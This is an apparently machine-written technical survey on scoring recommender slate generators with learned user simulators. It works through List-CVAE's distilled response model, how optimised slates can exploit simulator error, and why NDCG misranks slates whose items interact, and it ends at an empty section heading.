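# Evaluating slate generators with a learned user simulator, and how optimised slates exploit its errors

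## Slates, user models and simulators

A recommender system chooses which of many items, such as videos, products or songs, to show a user. It usually shows several at once, such as a row of five products in a shop or a page of ten clips in a video app. Researchers call such an ordered list a *slate*. The older way to fill a slate is to score each item separately and display the highest scorers. A newer kind of model, the *slate generator*, composes the whole list at once. Comparing generators requires scoring whole lists, and collecting those scores from live users is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often train a second model to predict how users would respond, and use its predictions instead. They disagree about how far to trust these predictions once a generator has searched for lists with high predicted scores.

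### What a slate is worth

*Variation Control and Evaluation for Generative Slate Recommendations* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses definitions that much of the literature shares. A slate is an ordered list s = (d₁, …, dₖ) of k items from a catalogue of n. The user's response is a vector r = (r₁, …, rₖ), where rᵢ is 1 if the user clicks the item in position i and 0 if not. The best slate has the highest *expected engagement*, E[r₁ + … + rₖ], the average number of clicks it would get over many showings. A shop can count purchases instead of clicks without changing anything else.

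This quantity is the *true score* of slate s, written f(s). It also depends on the user, but the notation omits this because it matters little in what follows. The score is "true" only about clicks. As *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) points out, nobody directly observes how much a user values a slate, and clicks or ratings are only signals of it.

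A small example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the screen has two positions and the catalogue three items. Shown alone, A gets a click with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.4. But A and B are near duplicates, say two clips of the same goal, and a user who has A in view has little reason to open B. B's probability therefore falls to 0.1 whenever A is beside it. Nothing else changes, and the order of the two items makes no difference. Expected values add up, so the true scores are:

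- f(A,B) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7
- f(A,C) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0
- f(B,C) = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9

The best slate leaves out the second most popular item.

These numbers are invented, but the situation is common. According to *CAViaR* (2023), a paper on video recommendation at Facebook, models that predict engagement tend to put very similar videos at the top. A product can also sell better next to a similar but more expensive one, which *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* (Huzhang, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes as the decoy effect. The same paper cites evidence that a user who has just clicked one item becomes less likely to click the next.

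A *ranker* ignores all of this. It scores each item separately, sorts the items by score and shows the top k. Huzhang and colleagues point out that classic ranking models assume the items have no influence on one another. These models use p(Cᵢ | u) for the probability that customer u buys the item in place i, but in general that probability depends on everything displayed down to that place, p(Cᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ, u). In the example, a ranker given the exact stand-alone probabilities of the three items shows (A,B), the worst possible slate. Its scores for that slate add up to 1.1 expected clicks, but the true expected number is 0.7.

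A generator outputs the slate as a unit. The model in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from an e-commerce team at ByteDance, fills one position at a time, with each choice depending on the items already in place. List-CVAE, which Jiang, Gowal and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Beyond Greedy Ranking*, produces all positions together from one shared hidden code. Either kind of model can in principle learn that two particular items do not belong side by side. In *Seq2Slate*, Bello, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) also move away from scoring items separately because placing one item affects which others should go next to it.

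### Why almost no slate has ever reached a user

Finding the best slate by trying them all is impractical because there are too many. With n choices for each of k positions, there are nᵏ possible slates. Three items and two positions give nine, including repeats such as (A,A). If no item may appear twice, the count is n!/(n−k)!, which is six in this example. For a large catalogue, the two formulas give nearly the same result. In *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) calculate that 1,000 items and 10 positions, a modest size for a content platform, give about 9.6 × 10²⁹ slates without repeats and 10³⁰ with them. Showing each slate once, at a million per second, would take about 30 million billion years.

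Showing a slate once would not be enough to measure f anyway, because f is an average and clicks are random. Suppose the two clicks on (A,C) are independent. A single showing then gets no clicks with probability 0.24, one click with probability 0.52 and two with probability 0.24. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.01 takes about 4,800 showings.

Many systems pass the generator only a shortlist from the catalogue, a set-up called reranking. This reduces the number of possible slates but still leaves very many. *PSG* (2026) counts them with the same no-repeats formula, and choosing and ordering 10 items out of 50 gives about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ slates. Real data sets contain far fewer slates than are possible. For example, the purchase records that Jiang and colleagues prepared contain 375,000 slates of five products from a pool of 10,000, where 10²⁰ slates are possible.

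Unless a new system is very like the old one, it will usually choose slates that the old system's logs do not contain. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, treat this as the central difficulty in using those logs to estimate how the new system would perform. Any score for a slate missing from the logs has to be extrapolated from other slates.

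What a simulator learns from one slate can carry over to others, because slates share items and regularities such as "near duplicates compete". If only pairs of items interact, a system with 1,000 items and 10 positions has 45 pairs of positions and a million pairs of items for each, so there are 45 million interactions to learn. A busy site's logs can begin to cover that many, but not the 10³⁰ possible slates. This relies on an assumption about how people behave, which can be wrong in just the places where no data would reveal the error.

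### Three places a score can come from

The most direct source is *real users*. In a live A/B test, a company splits its traffic between two systems and compares what people do. Bonin and colleagues call this the gold standard, but note that an experiment may need millions of users to detect a small effect, takes weeks, and can worsen the service for those who get the inferior system. The test estimates the average of f over all the slates a system showed, but leaves the score of any single slate uncertain.

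A *hand-written user model* is a formula that researchers choose to give the probability of each response, used in place of real users. They set its parameters by assumption or from data. *CLAX* (2025), a software library for such models, gives two standard ones. In the position-based model, the probability of a click at position k is the probability that the user looks there multiplied by the attractiveness of the item. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops, so the probability of a click at position k is the attractiveness of that item multiplied by the probability that the user found none of the items above it attractive.

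The choice of formula can change which slate ranks best. With the stand-alone probabilities from the example, the cascade model gives (A,B) 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 expected clicks, (A,C) 0.76 and (B,C) 0.70, so the worst slate under f becomes the best. The cascade model makes items compete, since a click on the first ends the search, but it has no term for similarity. The multinomial logit model, a third common formula, which *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) discusses, also lacks one. In that model, the user picks an item with probability proportional to its appeal, so adding an item lowers every rival's probability by the same proportion, even if the new item duplicates one of them. The rule about A and B in the example is itself a hand-written user model that includes a similarity term.

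Larger simulators combine several such formulas. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues built one, *SARDINE*, in which invented users with invented tastes click according to an item's relevance and rank, and can grow bored. They do not claim it resembles a human mind. Formulas give researchers control because anyone can compute f for any slate, including slates no person has seen.

The remaining source is a *learned simulator*, a neural network trained to predict responses to a slate and then used in place of users. The expected engagement it predicts for a slate s is the *proxy score*, g(s). Huzhang and colleagues trained a typical example, which reads a list from top to bottom, keeps a running summary of earlier items, and outputs a purchase probability for each position; g(s) is the sum of those probabilities. Such networks are also called evaluators, reward models or response models. *Rethinking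 Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (2025) explains that their appeal is learning from data how responses depend on one another, whereas older models need a researcher to specify the dependence. *More Than a Score* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently begun to use large language models as simulated users too. Bonin and colleagues, for instance, ask a language model which of two slates a given user would prefer, which gives a choice between the slates but no click count.

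A learned simulator can be trained on responses from either of the other two sources. Most industrial systems use logs of real users. The alternative is *distillation*, in which a hand-written model produces the responses and a network learns to reproduce them. Jiang and colleagues used distillation to obtain the simulator that scored List-CVAE on synthetic data. After distillation, f(s) can still be computed for every slate, so the error of g can be measured. With logs, f is the behaviour of real people, and the only way to learn f(s) for a new slate is to show them that slate.

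This error, called *inflation*, is the proxy score minus the true score, g(s) − f(s). If the training data contained no slate with A beside B, the network may carry over B's usual click probability of 0.5 and predict 1.1 clicks for (A,B), an inflation of 0.4. The subtraction makes sense only when g is measured in clicks, and it is not always. ByteDance's reward model learns from logged clicks, orders and sales, but *OneTrans-GSR* treats its outputs as relative scores for comparing slates, not as calibrated click counts. Such a g can still rank slates in the wrong order.

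A learned simulator often helps to build a slate generator as well as evaluate it. *Reasoning While Recommending* (2026) describes the usual two-stage method, which first trains the evaluator on past interactions to approximate the true reward, then adjusts the generator to maximise the evaluator's reward for its lists. *PSG* uses the evaluator later, to select the highest-scoring of several lists the generator has proposed. In both cases, the system shows a slate because its g score is high, but the training data for g contain few or no slates like it.

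Researchers disagree about how far to trust a simulator's score. Jiang and colleagues use a simulator because it measures what they consider the right quantity, the expected number of responses to the whole slate, which ranking metrics such as NDCG (a measure that rewards relevant items near the top) do not. A second view is that the simulator's score fails once a generator optimises against it. Its main premise comes from Huzhang and colleagues, who warn that an evaluator may misjudge lists very different from its training data. A third view is that only the behaviour of real users can show how good a generator is, since a good result in a simulator does not guarantee one in the live system.

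## How List-CVAE was scored by a distilled user model

List-CVAE is the best-known slate generator whose scores come from a distilled simulator. Jiang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. They reported that it consistently beats greedy ranking, which sorts items by their individual scores, on simulated and real data and across several catalogue sizes. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimizing Slate Recommendations via Slate-CVAE* (Jiang, Gowal and colleagues, 2018), describes essentially the same generator under another name. Unlike the later paper, it also includes a test scored directly by the hand-written user model.

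### How List-CVAE produces a slate

A *variational auto-encoder* trains one neural network, the encoder, to compress an example into a short list of numbers, the latent code z, and another, the decoder, to rebuild the example from z. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple probability distribution, so the decoder can later generate new examples from codes drawn from that distribution. A *conditional* variational auto-encoder (CVAE) gives both networks an extra input, the condition c. In List-CVAE, each example is a slate s, and c is a user's response to it. For a slate with ten positions, c is a string of ten zeros and ones.

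In the 2018 version, Jiang and colleagues train the two networks by minimising

β · KL[Q(z | s, c) ‖ P(z)] − E[log P(s | z, c)]

The first part of this expression, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution Q of the encoder's codes is from P, the distribution from which new codes are later drawn. The second part is large when the decoder gives a low probability to the slate it should rebuild. The weight β rises from 0 to 1 over 40,000 training steps.

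List-CVAE generates a slate from a randomly drawn z, with c set to the ideal response, (1, …, 1), which means a click on every item. The decoder outputs one point for each position in the slate. Every item has an *embedding*, a short vector that represents it, and each position gets the item whose embedding is nearest to its point.

In the simulated tests the training slates are uniformly random, so by Bayes' rule a perfectly trained List-CVAE would produce each slate with a probability proportional to its chance of getting a click in every position. The procedure does not search for the slate with the highest score. In the earlier example of three items, two of them near duplicates, if clicks are independent and slates that repeat an item are excluded, (A,B) gets two clicks with probability 0.06, (A,C) with probability 0.24 and (B,C) with probability 0.20. A perfect List-CVAE would therefore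 show (A,C) 48% of the time, (B,C) 40% and (A,B) 12%, for an average true score of 0.92. The best slate scores 1.0, a random slate averages 0.87, and the ranker's slate scores 0.7.

The preference for good slates is far stronger with ten positions. A slate with a click probability of 0.9 in every position appears about 360 times as often as one with 0.5 in every position. But List-CVAE trains on slates and the responses to them, never on a simulator's score for its own output, so it has less opportunity to exploit a simulator's errors than a generator trained directly on an evaluator's reward.

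### The formula

The hand-written user model starts from two sets of random numbers. Each item d has an attractiveness A(d), drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each combination of two items and two positions has a multiplier W, drawn from a normal distribution. The 2018 version gives that distribution a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability of a click in position i is

P(rᵢ = 1) = A(dᵢ) × W(i, dᵢ, 1, d₁) × … × W(i, dᵢ, i, dᵢ)

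and the formula replaces any result below 0 by 0 and any result above 1 by 1. Suppose an item of attractiveness 0.5 stands in position 3, and the two items above it contribute multipliers of 1.4 and 0.9. Its click probability is 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.9 = 0.63. With multipliers of 1.8 and 1.5 the product would be 1.35, so a click would be certain. (The last factor in the formula links an item to itself. The accompanying text speaks only of items shown earlier, so that factor may be a slip, and the example leaves it out.)

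In this simulation, the response to an item depends heavily on the other items in the slate. The last item in a ten-item slate is subject to nine multipliers, one from each item above it. Their product has a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of about 2.5, so its variation far outweighs the differences in attractiveness between items. The multipliers also lack the regularities of real slates, because each is a separate random draw. For example, the effect of item 17 on item 40 can't be used to predict the effect of item 18 on item 40.

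Someone who knew all the multipliers could still build an excellent slate easily, one position at a time. Whatever items fill the earlier positions, each candidate for the next position has its own new multipliers. A rough calculation with the 2018 settings suggests that at least several candidates in a hundred reach a click probability of 1. Even with a catalogue of 100 items, there is therefore almost certainly a slate with an expected ten clicks, or very close to ten. The task is hard because a learning system has to infer the multipliers from random clicks on random slates.

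### The network that stands in for it

In the published tests, Jiang and colleagues score List-CVAE's slates with a neural network distilled from this formula, which they call the response model, rather than with the formula itself. The network turns each item into an embedding of 8 numbers and joins the embeddings of the whole slate end to end, giving 80 numbers for ten items. These pass through two hidden layers and then a softmax layer, which assigns a probability to each of the 2ᵏ possible responses to the slate, or 1,024 for ten positions. The proxy score g(s) is the slate's expected number of clicks, which is the average of r₁ + … + rₖ under those probabilities.

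Because a generator produces many different slates, Jiang and colleagues score it by taking 100,000 of them and averaging the responses that the network predicts. Each slate's predicted total is between 0 and 10 clicks, so the standard deviation is at most 5 and the standard error of the average is at most 0.016 clicks. Any serious error in the scores must therefore come from the difference between the network and the formula, which drawing more slates does not reduce.

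The 2018 version suggests that the switch to a network was meant to test the models with item embeddings. Its tests on very small catalogues represent each item by a separate input, and it introduces the network to see how the models perform when each item has a short embedding instead. Training the network produces these embeddings, while the formula offers no natural ones because its items resemble each other only in attractiveness. Saving computation does not explain the switch, since a complete table of multipliers for 1,000 items and ten positions takes about 400 megabytes, and scoring a slate from it takes a few dozen multiplications.

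### Scores with simulated users

The published paper's smaller tests use catalogues of 100 and 1,000 items and slates of ten. All models train on random slates with responses and are then tested on producing good ones. List-CVAE falls a little short of a perfect ten clicks, but it passes the greedy baselines after a few training steps.

Scores near the maximum mean that the network has learned strong interactions between items, not only how attractive each item is. A network that had learned only how each item does alongside typical other items could not predict close to ten clicks for any slate, because under the formula even a very attractive item is unlikely to be clicked at the bottom of most slates. The scores don't show whether the learned interactions match the formula's.

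In the 2018 version, Jiang and colleagues attribute the small shortfall from ten clicks to noise in the users' responses. If the network is much simpler than the formula, its best slates are easier to find, so a score near the maximum would partly reflect that simplicity as well as the quality of the generator.

### Scores with purchase logs

The real-data experiment uses Yoochoose, a set of shopping records from the 2015 RecSys Challenge, a recommendation contest. Each slate has five positions, and the catalogue has 10,000 products. No formula exists for how these shoppers respond, so a new network learns to predict their responses from the logged ones. List-CVAE also scores higher than the greedy baselines on this network's predictions.

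Jiang and colleagues formed each slate from five products that a shopper clicked one after another, not from a list that a shop displayed. The response records which of the five the shopper bought, so the network learns how many of five products people buy given that they chose to click them, in that order. Nobody has chosen to click the five products in a generator's slate. Its proxy score therefore estimates purchases by an imaginary shopper who clicks through the whole list, while a shop owner deciding what to display needs to know how shoppers would respond to seeing it. Jiang and colleagues also removed slates without any purchase until such slates made up half of the data. This gives the network a larger share of slates with purchases to learn from, but it raises the predicted purchase rates well above those of the original logs. The scores can still be used to compare methods, but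 not to forecast sales.

Two larger tests extend the catalogue to 1 million and 2 million items. In each, only 10,000 items are products from the logs. Jiang and colleagues made the synthetic items by adding small random noise to the representations of the real products, and used the response model to supply responses to them. The larger test has an average of 199 noisy copies of each real product. List-CVAE can select from this catalogue of two million and still beat the baselines, which is a useful engineering result, but the larger tests provide no more information about shoppers than the test with 10,000 products. A synthetic item corresponds to nothing anyone could buy, so it has no true score to compare with, and a high score on it means only that the generator chose an item that the response model rates highly.

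Jiang and colleagues also tested whether List-CVAE can produce slates better than any it has seen. This matters because a company's logs may contain few slates on which every item succeeded, so the ideal response (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) may be rare or absent in the training data. They removed all slates with more than a set number of purchases from the Yoochoose training data, and lowered the limit step by step. With at most two purchases per training slate, List-CVAE still overtook the greedy baselines. With at most one, it no longer learned much about how products interact, as one would expect from data in which no two products in a slate were bought together.

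The paper's best evidence that List-CVAE learns something general about combinations of products comes from a test that trains it on slates with at most two purchases, then conditions it on five. The scoring weakens this evidence somewhat. List-CVAE has to extrapolate in this test, and the network that scores its slates may be extrapolating too, because slates with five purchases are rare in the logs. List-CVAE also uses that network's embeddings. If the network was trained on the full logs, as the set-up suggests, the embeddings already contain information from the slates that the test was supposed to withhold.

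### How much of the formula the network can hold

The number of multipliers in the formula partly determines how far the network must depart from it. For 1,000 items and ten positions, the full table has 10² × 1,000² = 10⁸ entries. The response to an item depends only on that item and those shown before it, so the only entries that matter are the 45 million pairwise interactions counted earlier and the 10,000 that link an item to itself.

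The table below compares this with the size of the network. In the paper, the generator's hidden layers have a width of 128, and the count assumes the same width for the response model. The last row assumes 40,000 training steps with 128 random slates per step, as for the generator in the 2018 version.

| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers linking different positions | 450,000 | 45,000,000 |
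| Numbers in the item embeddings | 800 | 8,000 |
| All parameters of the network | about 160,000 | about 167,000 |
| Appearances of a given pair of items in a given pair of positions | about 510 | about 5 |

Only the embeddings distinguish one item from another. With 1,000 items, each item takes part in about 90,000 multipliers but is represented by 8 numbers. This suggests that the network loses interactions but does not prove it, because the other layers can also store information about particular combinations. Counting bits gives a firmer bound. At 32 bits per parameter, the whole network holds about 5.3 million bits, or 0.12 bits per multiplier, and recording whether each multiplier raises or lowers the click probability would take a full bit. The network must therefore lose most of the interactions at this size, however well it trains, unless its hidden layers are much wider than the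 generator's.

The training data also contain too little information to estimate a pair's multiplier. A given pair of items appears in given positions about five times, and each time the response is a single click or no click, which also depends on up to eight other multipliers.

The network has a better chance of copying the formula at 100 items, where it has about 11 bits of storage per multiplier and each pair appears about 500 times. These figures don't rule out a faithful copy, but ordinary training might not find one, especially with 8 numbers per item. The copy could be tolerable at 100 items and poor at 1,000. The network's error on held-out slates would show how good it is at either size, but Jiang and colleagues don't report it. They also don't give the formula's score for any slate that the network scored.

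A poor copy of the user model inflates a generator's score when the generator tends to produce slates that the copy overrates. Whether it does depends on what the generator and the copying network have in common. If the network averaged over interactions it could not learn, its predictions would be too high for some slates and too low for others, including excellent slates whose quality depends on a favourable combination of multipliers.

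List-CVAE and all the baselines use the item embeddings that the response model learned. If two items have almost the same embedding, the response model predicts almost the same response whichever one is on the slate, although under the formula one may do well there and the other badly. List-CVAE's decoder chooses items by their distance in this same embedding space, so it can easily pick the wrong one. Under the formula, that mistake could reduce the number of clicks by several, because the wrong item also changes the click probabilities of everything below it, but the proxy score hardly changes.

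### Where the training responses came from

How serious this is depends on whether the formula or the network generated the responses to List-CVAE's random training slates in the tests with 100 and 1,000 items. The paper doesn't specify which. Its description of the simulated data suggests the formula, because it introduces the formula first and says that all models train on random slates with their generated responses. But the 2018 version says that the network "officiates as our new simulation environment", and an environment would normally produce the training responses as well as the scores.

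If the network produced them, it is the ground truth of the experiment, so the proxy score equals the true score and inflation is zero by definition. The comparison with the baselines validly shows that List-CVAE finds better slates than greedy ranking does in a world that behaves like this network. But the formula's only role was to shape the network, so the result no longer shows that List-CVAE can handle arbitrary interactions between items. The network's world is also much easier to learn than the formula's, because 8 numbers per item describe everything about the item that affects a response, and List-CVAE is given those numbers. A real recommender has to learn its own description of each product, with no way to confirm that the description includes everything relevant to a customer.

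If the formula produced the training responses, the tests are harder and the scores less certain. List-CVAE then learns from one user model and is scored by another, so its score could be too high or too low by any amount. A generator that learned a real interaction missing from the network would get no credit for it, while the shared embeddings would hide some of the generator's mistakes, as with the two items above. At 1,000 items, each pair appears only five times, which is too few to learn most multipliers, so neither List-CVAE nor the network can have learned much about the formula's interactions. A score near ten would then be hard to explain unless both had learned similar errors, and the shared embeddings are the obvious way that could happen. This makes the network the more plausible source of the training responses at that size, although the paper does not confirm it.

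In the Yoochoose tests, the responses for real products come from the logs, and those for synthetic items come from the network that will also score the generator. As the catalogue grows from 10,000 to 2 million items, the generator goes from learning from shoppers to learning largely from that network.

### The test scored by the formula

In the smallest tests in the 2018 version, with 2 to 9 items and slates of 1 to 4, Jiang and colleagues score every slate with the formula rather than a learned simulator. At this size they can also find the best possible slate by checking every one. Averaged over ten independent runs, the generator beats the greedy baseline in every case they show and comes close to the best possible score.

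The baseline in these tests estimates a click probability for each item separately, then fills every position with the highest-scoring item, so a slate of four shows one item four times. This is unusual, since a real ranker would normally show four different items. But the comparison with the best possible slate does not depend on the baseline, and it shows that this kind of generator can find slates that are good under the true objective.

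The setup with nine items and four positions is easy for the generator because it has only 9⁴ = 6,561 possible slates. A run of 40,000 steps with 128 slates each draws about 5.1 million, so every possible slate appears in training about 780 times. The smallest setup in the published paper has 100 items and ten positions, which give 10²⁰ possible slates. Nearly every slate the generator produces there was absent from its training data, and only the network scores it.

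## Why ranking metrics such as NDCG miss expected engagement

Jiang and colleagues had a sound reason to evaluate List-CVAE with a learned simulator instead of a ranking metric, at least for slates whose items affect one another. A ranking metric, which much of recommender research uses, would have avoided the simulator's uncertainties.

### The formula and the three-item example

*Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) gives each item a relevance label, divides the label by a number that grows with the item's position, and adds up the results:

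DCG = rel₁ / log₂(2) + rel₂ / log₂(3) + … + relₖ / log₂(k + 1)

DCG adds up the items' relevance labels (rel), counting the first position in full, the second at 63% and the tenth at 29%. *Normalised* DCG, or NDCG, divides this sum by the DCG of an ideal list, which shows the items with the highest labels in descending order, so a perfect list scores 1. Some papers use 2^rel − 1 in place of rel, as *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* (2026) does, but the result is the same when every label is 0 or 1.

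NDCG's relevance labels usually come from clicks or purchases, but they don't have to come from users. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (2026), which treats NDCG as a standard metric for slates, uses labels that follow rules supplied by a broadcaster's curators.

In the earlier example, A, B and C have stand-alone click probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, but B's probability drops to 0.1 when it appears beside A, its near duplicate. If the stand-alone probabilities are the labels, the ideal list is (A,B), with a DCG of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.92.

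| Slate | DCG | NDCG | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| (B,A) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| (A,C) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| (B,C) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.9 |

NDCG gives a perfect score to the pair of duplicates, which is the worst choice. Even in the wrong order, that pair scores higher than the best slate. More data would not help, because the labels in this example are already exact.

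### Where the error comes from

Most of the error in the table comes from ignoring interactions between items. NDCG gives each item one label, so B is worth 0.5 whether or not A is on the screen. Removing the position discount would still leave (A,B) wrongly ranked above (A,C), because their labels add up to 1.1 and 1.0 respectively.

The discount causes a different problem, because it makes the score highest when the best item comes first. In the example, order makes no difference to users, yet swapping A and B lowers NDCG by 0.04. With the random multipliers used in the List-CVAE tests, moving the most attractive item to the top can even reduce total clicks. DCG also counts a click in tenth position as only 0.29 of a click, while expected engagement counts it in full.

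Real labels add another source of error because they come from logs of an older system. Suppose that system always showed (A,B), and the logs give A a click rate of 0.6 and B a click rate of 0.1. B's rate is correct only when B is shown with A, but the metric also uses it to score (B,C), where B's click rate would be 0.5.

C has no record, and an item without a recorded click normally gets a label of 0, as if users had seen it and ignored it. With these labels, (A,B) still has an NDCG of 1.00, while (A,C) gets 0.90 and (B,C) only 0.15. If the old system had always shown (B,C) instead, (B,C) would get 1.00 and the best slate 0.34. A generator therefore scores lower for departing from the old system, even when its slate is better.

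Normalisation can also change which of two systems wins. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, prove this with an example of two users and two items, where each system shows a single item. The first user values item 1 at 1.0 and item 2 at 0, and the second values them at 1.0 and 2.5. A system that always shows item 1 has an average DCG of 1.00, and a system that always shows item 2 has 1.25, so the second is better. Dividing each user's score by the best score possible for that user gives the first system 1.0 and 0.4, an average of 0.70, and the second 0 and 1.0, an average of 0.50. The order has reversed. (The published example divides by the sum of the two items' values for each user, which gives 0.64 and 0.36, but the reversal is the same.)

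Jeunen and colleagues trained 192 recommendation models on half of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, a public film data set, and tested them on the other half. NDCG and DCG disagreed about which model was better in about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs. The disagreement disappears when every user has the same number of test items, because NDCG then divides every user's DCG by the same number.

The choice of divisor also matters when comparing published NDCG figures. *Training with Missed Targets in Generative Recommendation* (2026) distinguishes an NDCG whose ideal list includes every relevant item from one whose ideal list leaves out items the system never retrieved, and warns that their values are not comparable.

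### What Jiang and colleagues argued

Jiang and colleagues reject NDCG, mean average precision (MAP, another score that rewards relevant items near the top) and inverse propensity scoring. They argue that such metrics either need a prediction score for each item or assume that more relevant items should come earlier, which unfairly favours greedy ranking. They also find diversity metrics too limiting, because a more diverse slate does not always get more responses. They concede that all these metrics may be more transparent than a simulator, but say that none measures the goal, the expected total number of responses.

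The example supports the claim that NDCG favours rankers over slate generators. When the labels are stand-alone click rates, a ranker that predicts them perfectly has an NDCG of 1.00 by construction, regardless of how users respond to its slates. A slate generator can match that score but not exceed it, so NDCG cannot measure the improvement that slate generators are meant to provide.

The argument about diversity also holds. A diversity metric would correctly rank (A,B) last in the example, but it can't distinguish (A,C) from (B,C). It would also rank the wrong slates higher where similar products help each other sell, as in the decoy effect.

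A combination of metrics can do better than NDCG alone. Bonin and colleagues approximate a slate's value to a user with a weighted sum of measures such as NDCG, diversity and novelty (how rare its items are). In the example, adding a bonus of more than about 0.18 to the NDCG of every slate without duplicates puts the three pairs in the right order. But choosing the bonus requires knowing how strongly users react to duplicates, and a different catalogue might need a negative bonus.

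Jiang and colleagues overstate their case in two places. NDCG and MAP need an ordered list, which a slate already is, rather than prediction scores. More seriously, they include inverse propensity scoring, which is not a ranking metric. It estimates the expected reward of a new system by giving more weight to logged outcomes that the new system would produce more often than the old one did. Its target is therefore the same E[r₁ + … + rₖ] that Jiang and colleagues want to measure, and it makes no assumption about which item should come first.

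They had a better reason to reject the method, which in its basic form uses only logged slates that the new system might also show. With 10²⁰ possible slates, such slates are extremely rare in the log.

### The case for a simulator

A simulator can avoid these faults because it scores the slate as a whole. It needs no rule about which item comes first and no ideal list to divide by, and it can give a sensible prediction for an item that the old system never showed alongside the others in the slate. Better data about how A and B compete can bring a simulator's scores closer to the true ones, whereas NDCG scores (A,B) higher even with perfect labels.

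In *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) argue that metrics such as recall and NDCG correlate too poorly with live results to show which system will succeed. They also invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical measure tends to stop being informative once people try to control it. Most of them worked at the advertising company Criteo, and in their experience companies often choose a system for live testing because its recommendations look sensible, even when its offline metrics are no better. A simulator at least lets researchers compute the reward they care about.

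Aouali and colleagues separate two uses of simulators. The first is to test whether a learning method can discover how artificial users behave and exploit what it learns. A method that passes is then trained on real logs before deployment. The artificial users can differ from real people, provided that methods that learn well from one also tend to learn well from the other. The second use is to build a simulator from past data, score new recommendations with it and deploy the best-scoring ones directly. This requires an accurate simulator, and Aouali and colleagues think this use is probably too idealistic as stated.

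List-CVAE's tests on random formulas fit the first use. The Yoochoose tests are closer to the second, since the network learns from real shoppers, although nobody deployed the result. Aouali and colleagues give RecoGym and RecSim as examples of simulators, and in both, researchers specify how users behave. Their argument therefore applies more directly to a hand-written user model than to a network that imitates users. They admit that any simulator is likely to differ from the real world, and that it is speculative whether their proposal will work.

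### When DCG does estimate expected engagement

Olivier Jeunen, one of the researchers who made that case for simulation, also led the later study that gives DCG its best defence. In it, Jeunen and colleagues ask when DCG would match the result of a live experiment. Their answer treats DCG as a form of off-policy evaluation, which uses logs from an old system to estimate how a new one would perform. Each logged click gets a weight:

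weight = P(user views the new position) / P(user views the old position)

Suppose users always view the first position and view the second half the time. A click logged in second position then counts double if the new system moves that item to first position. The average of these weighted clicks is an unbiased estimate of the new system's reward if five assumptions hold:

- What a user sees in one session does not affect responses in another.
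- The probability of viewing an item depends only on its position.
- The response to an item does not depend on the other items in the list.
- The probability of a click is the probability of viewing the item multiplied by the item's quality for that user.
- The old system gave some exposure to every item that the new system would show.

This lets us interpret the discount as the probability that a user looks at a position. Even when all five assumptions hold, the usual formula's logarithm is only a guess at how attention declines, and raw clicks understate the quality of items that the old system placed low. Jeunen and colleagues therefore estimate the viewing probabilities from data. Even with these estimates, NDCG can still reverse the order of two systems because it divides by each user's ideal score.

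The third assumption rules out the interactions that slate generators are designed to exploit. If all the assumptions hold and users look less often at lower positions, the best slate sorts items by quality, and an accurate ranker will find it. Bello and colleagues wrote that a ranker is also optimal on two standard search benchmarks, whose labels rate each item independently, and that their own slate model would be unnecessary there. DCG is therefore guaranteed to be right only where a slate generator has no advantage over an accurate ranker.

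DCG can still be useful when the assumption fails. Suppose the old system showed each of the three pairs equally often, and users always view both positions. The logged click rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for C and 0.3 for B, since B gets 0.1 beside A and 0.5 beside C. The weighted DCG estimate is then 0.9 for (A,B), 1.0 for (A,C) and 0.7 for (B,C). The best pair gets the highest estimate because B's average already includes some of A's negative effect on it, but the other two pairs are in the wrong order. DCG's accuracy depends on how strongly the items interact and how varied the logged slates are.

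### How well DCG tracked a live experiment

Jeunen and colleagues compared DCG and NDCG with a week-long live experiment on a short-video platform with over 40 million users. For each day, they calculated the average number of positive responses per session and the offline estimate from each metric. In the main feed, with explicit responses such as likes, DCG's correlation with the live average was 0.98 for the old ranking system and 0.91 for the new one, while NDCG's was −0.91 and −0.80. DCG did much worse with implicit responses, such as watching a video to the end, where its correlations were 0.70 and 0.17, neither statistically significant. Jeunen and colleagues suspect that interactions between videos are the cause. Tapping a video takes the user out of the main feed, so whether someone watches one video there depends heavily on the others.

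The reported p-values imply that each correlation rests on only five or six days. The correlations also show whether a metric tracks changes in one system over time, but a developer needs to know which of two systems is better. A second test compared two systems, using 20 measured improvements from four kinds of response over five days. DCG and NDCG both got the direction right all 20 times, though DCG detected statistically significant gains more often over a wide range of settings. But all 20 came from one experiment in which the new system was better, so a metric that always ranked the new system higher would also have been right every time.

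The platform was also a favourable setting for DCG, because each video fills most of a phone screen. The third assumption is much less plausible for a shelf of five products, which a shopper compares at a glance. In a simulation where items do interact, Huzhang and colleagues found that NDCG and the true score gave conflicting results for their own reranker.

### What else speaks for ranking metrics

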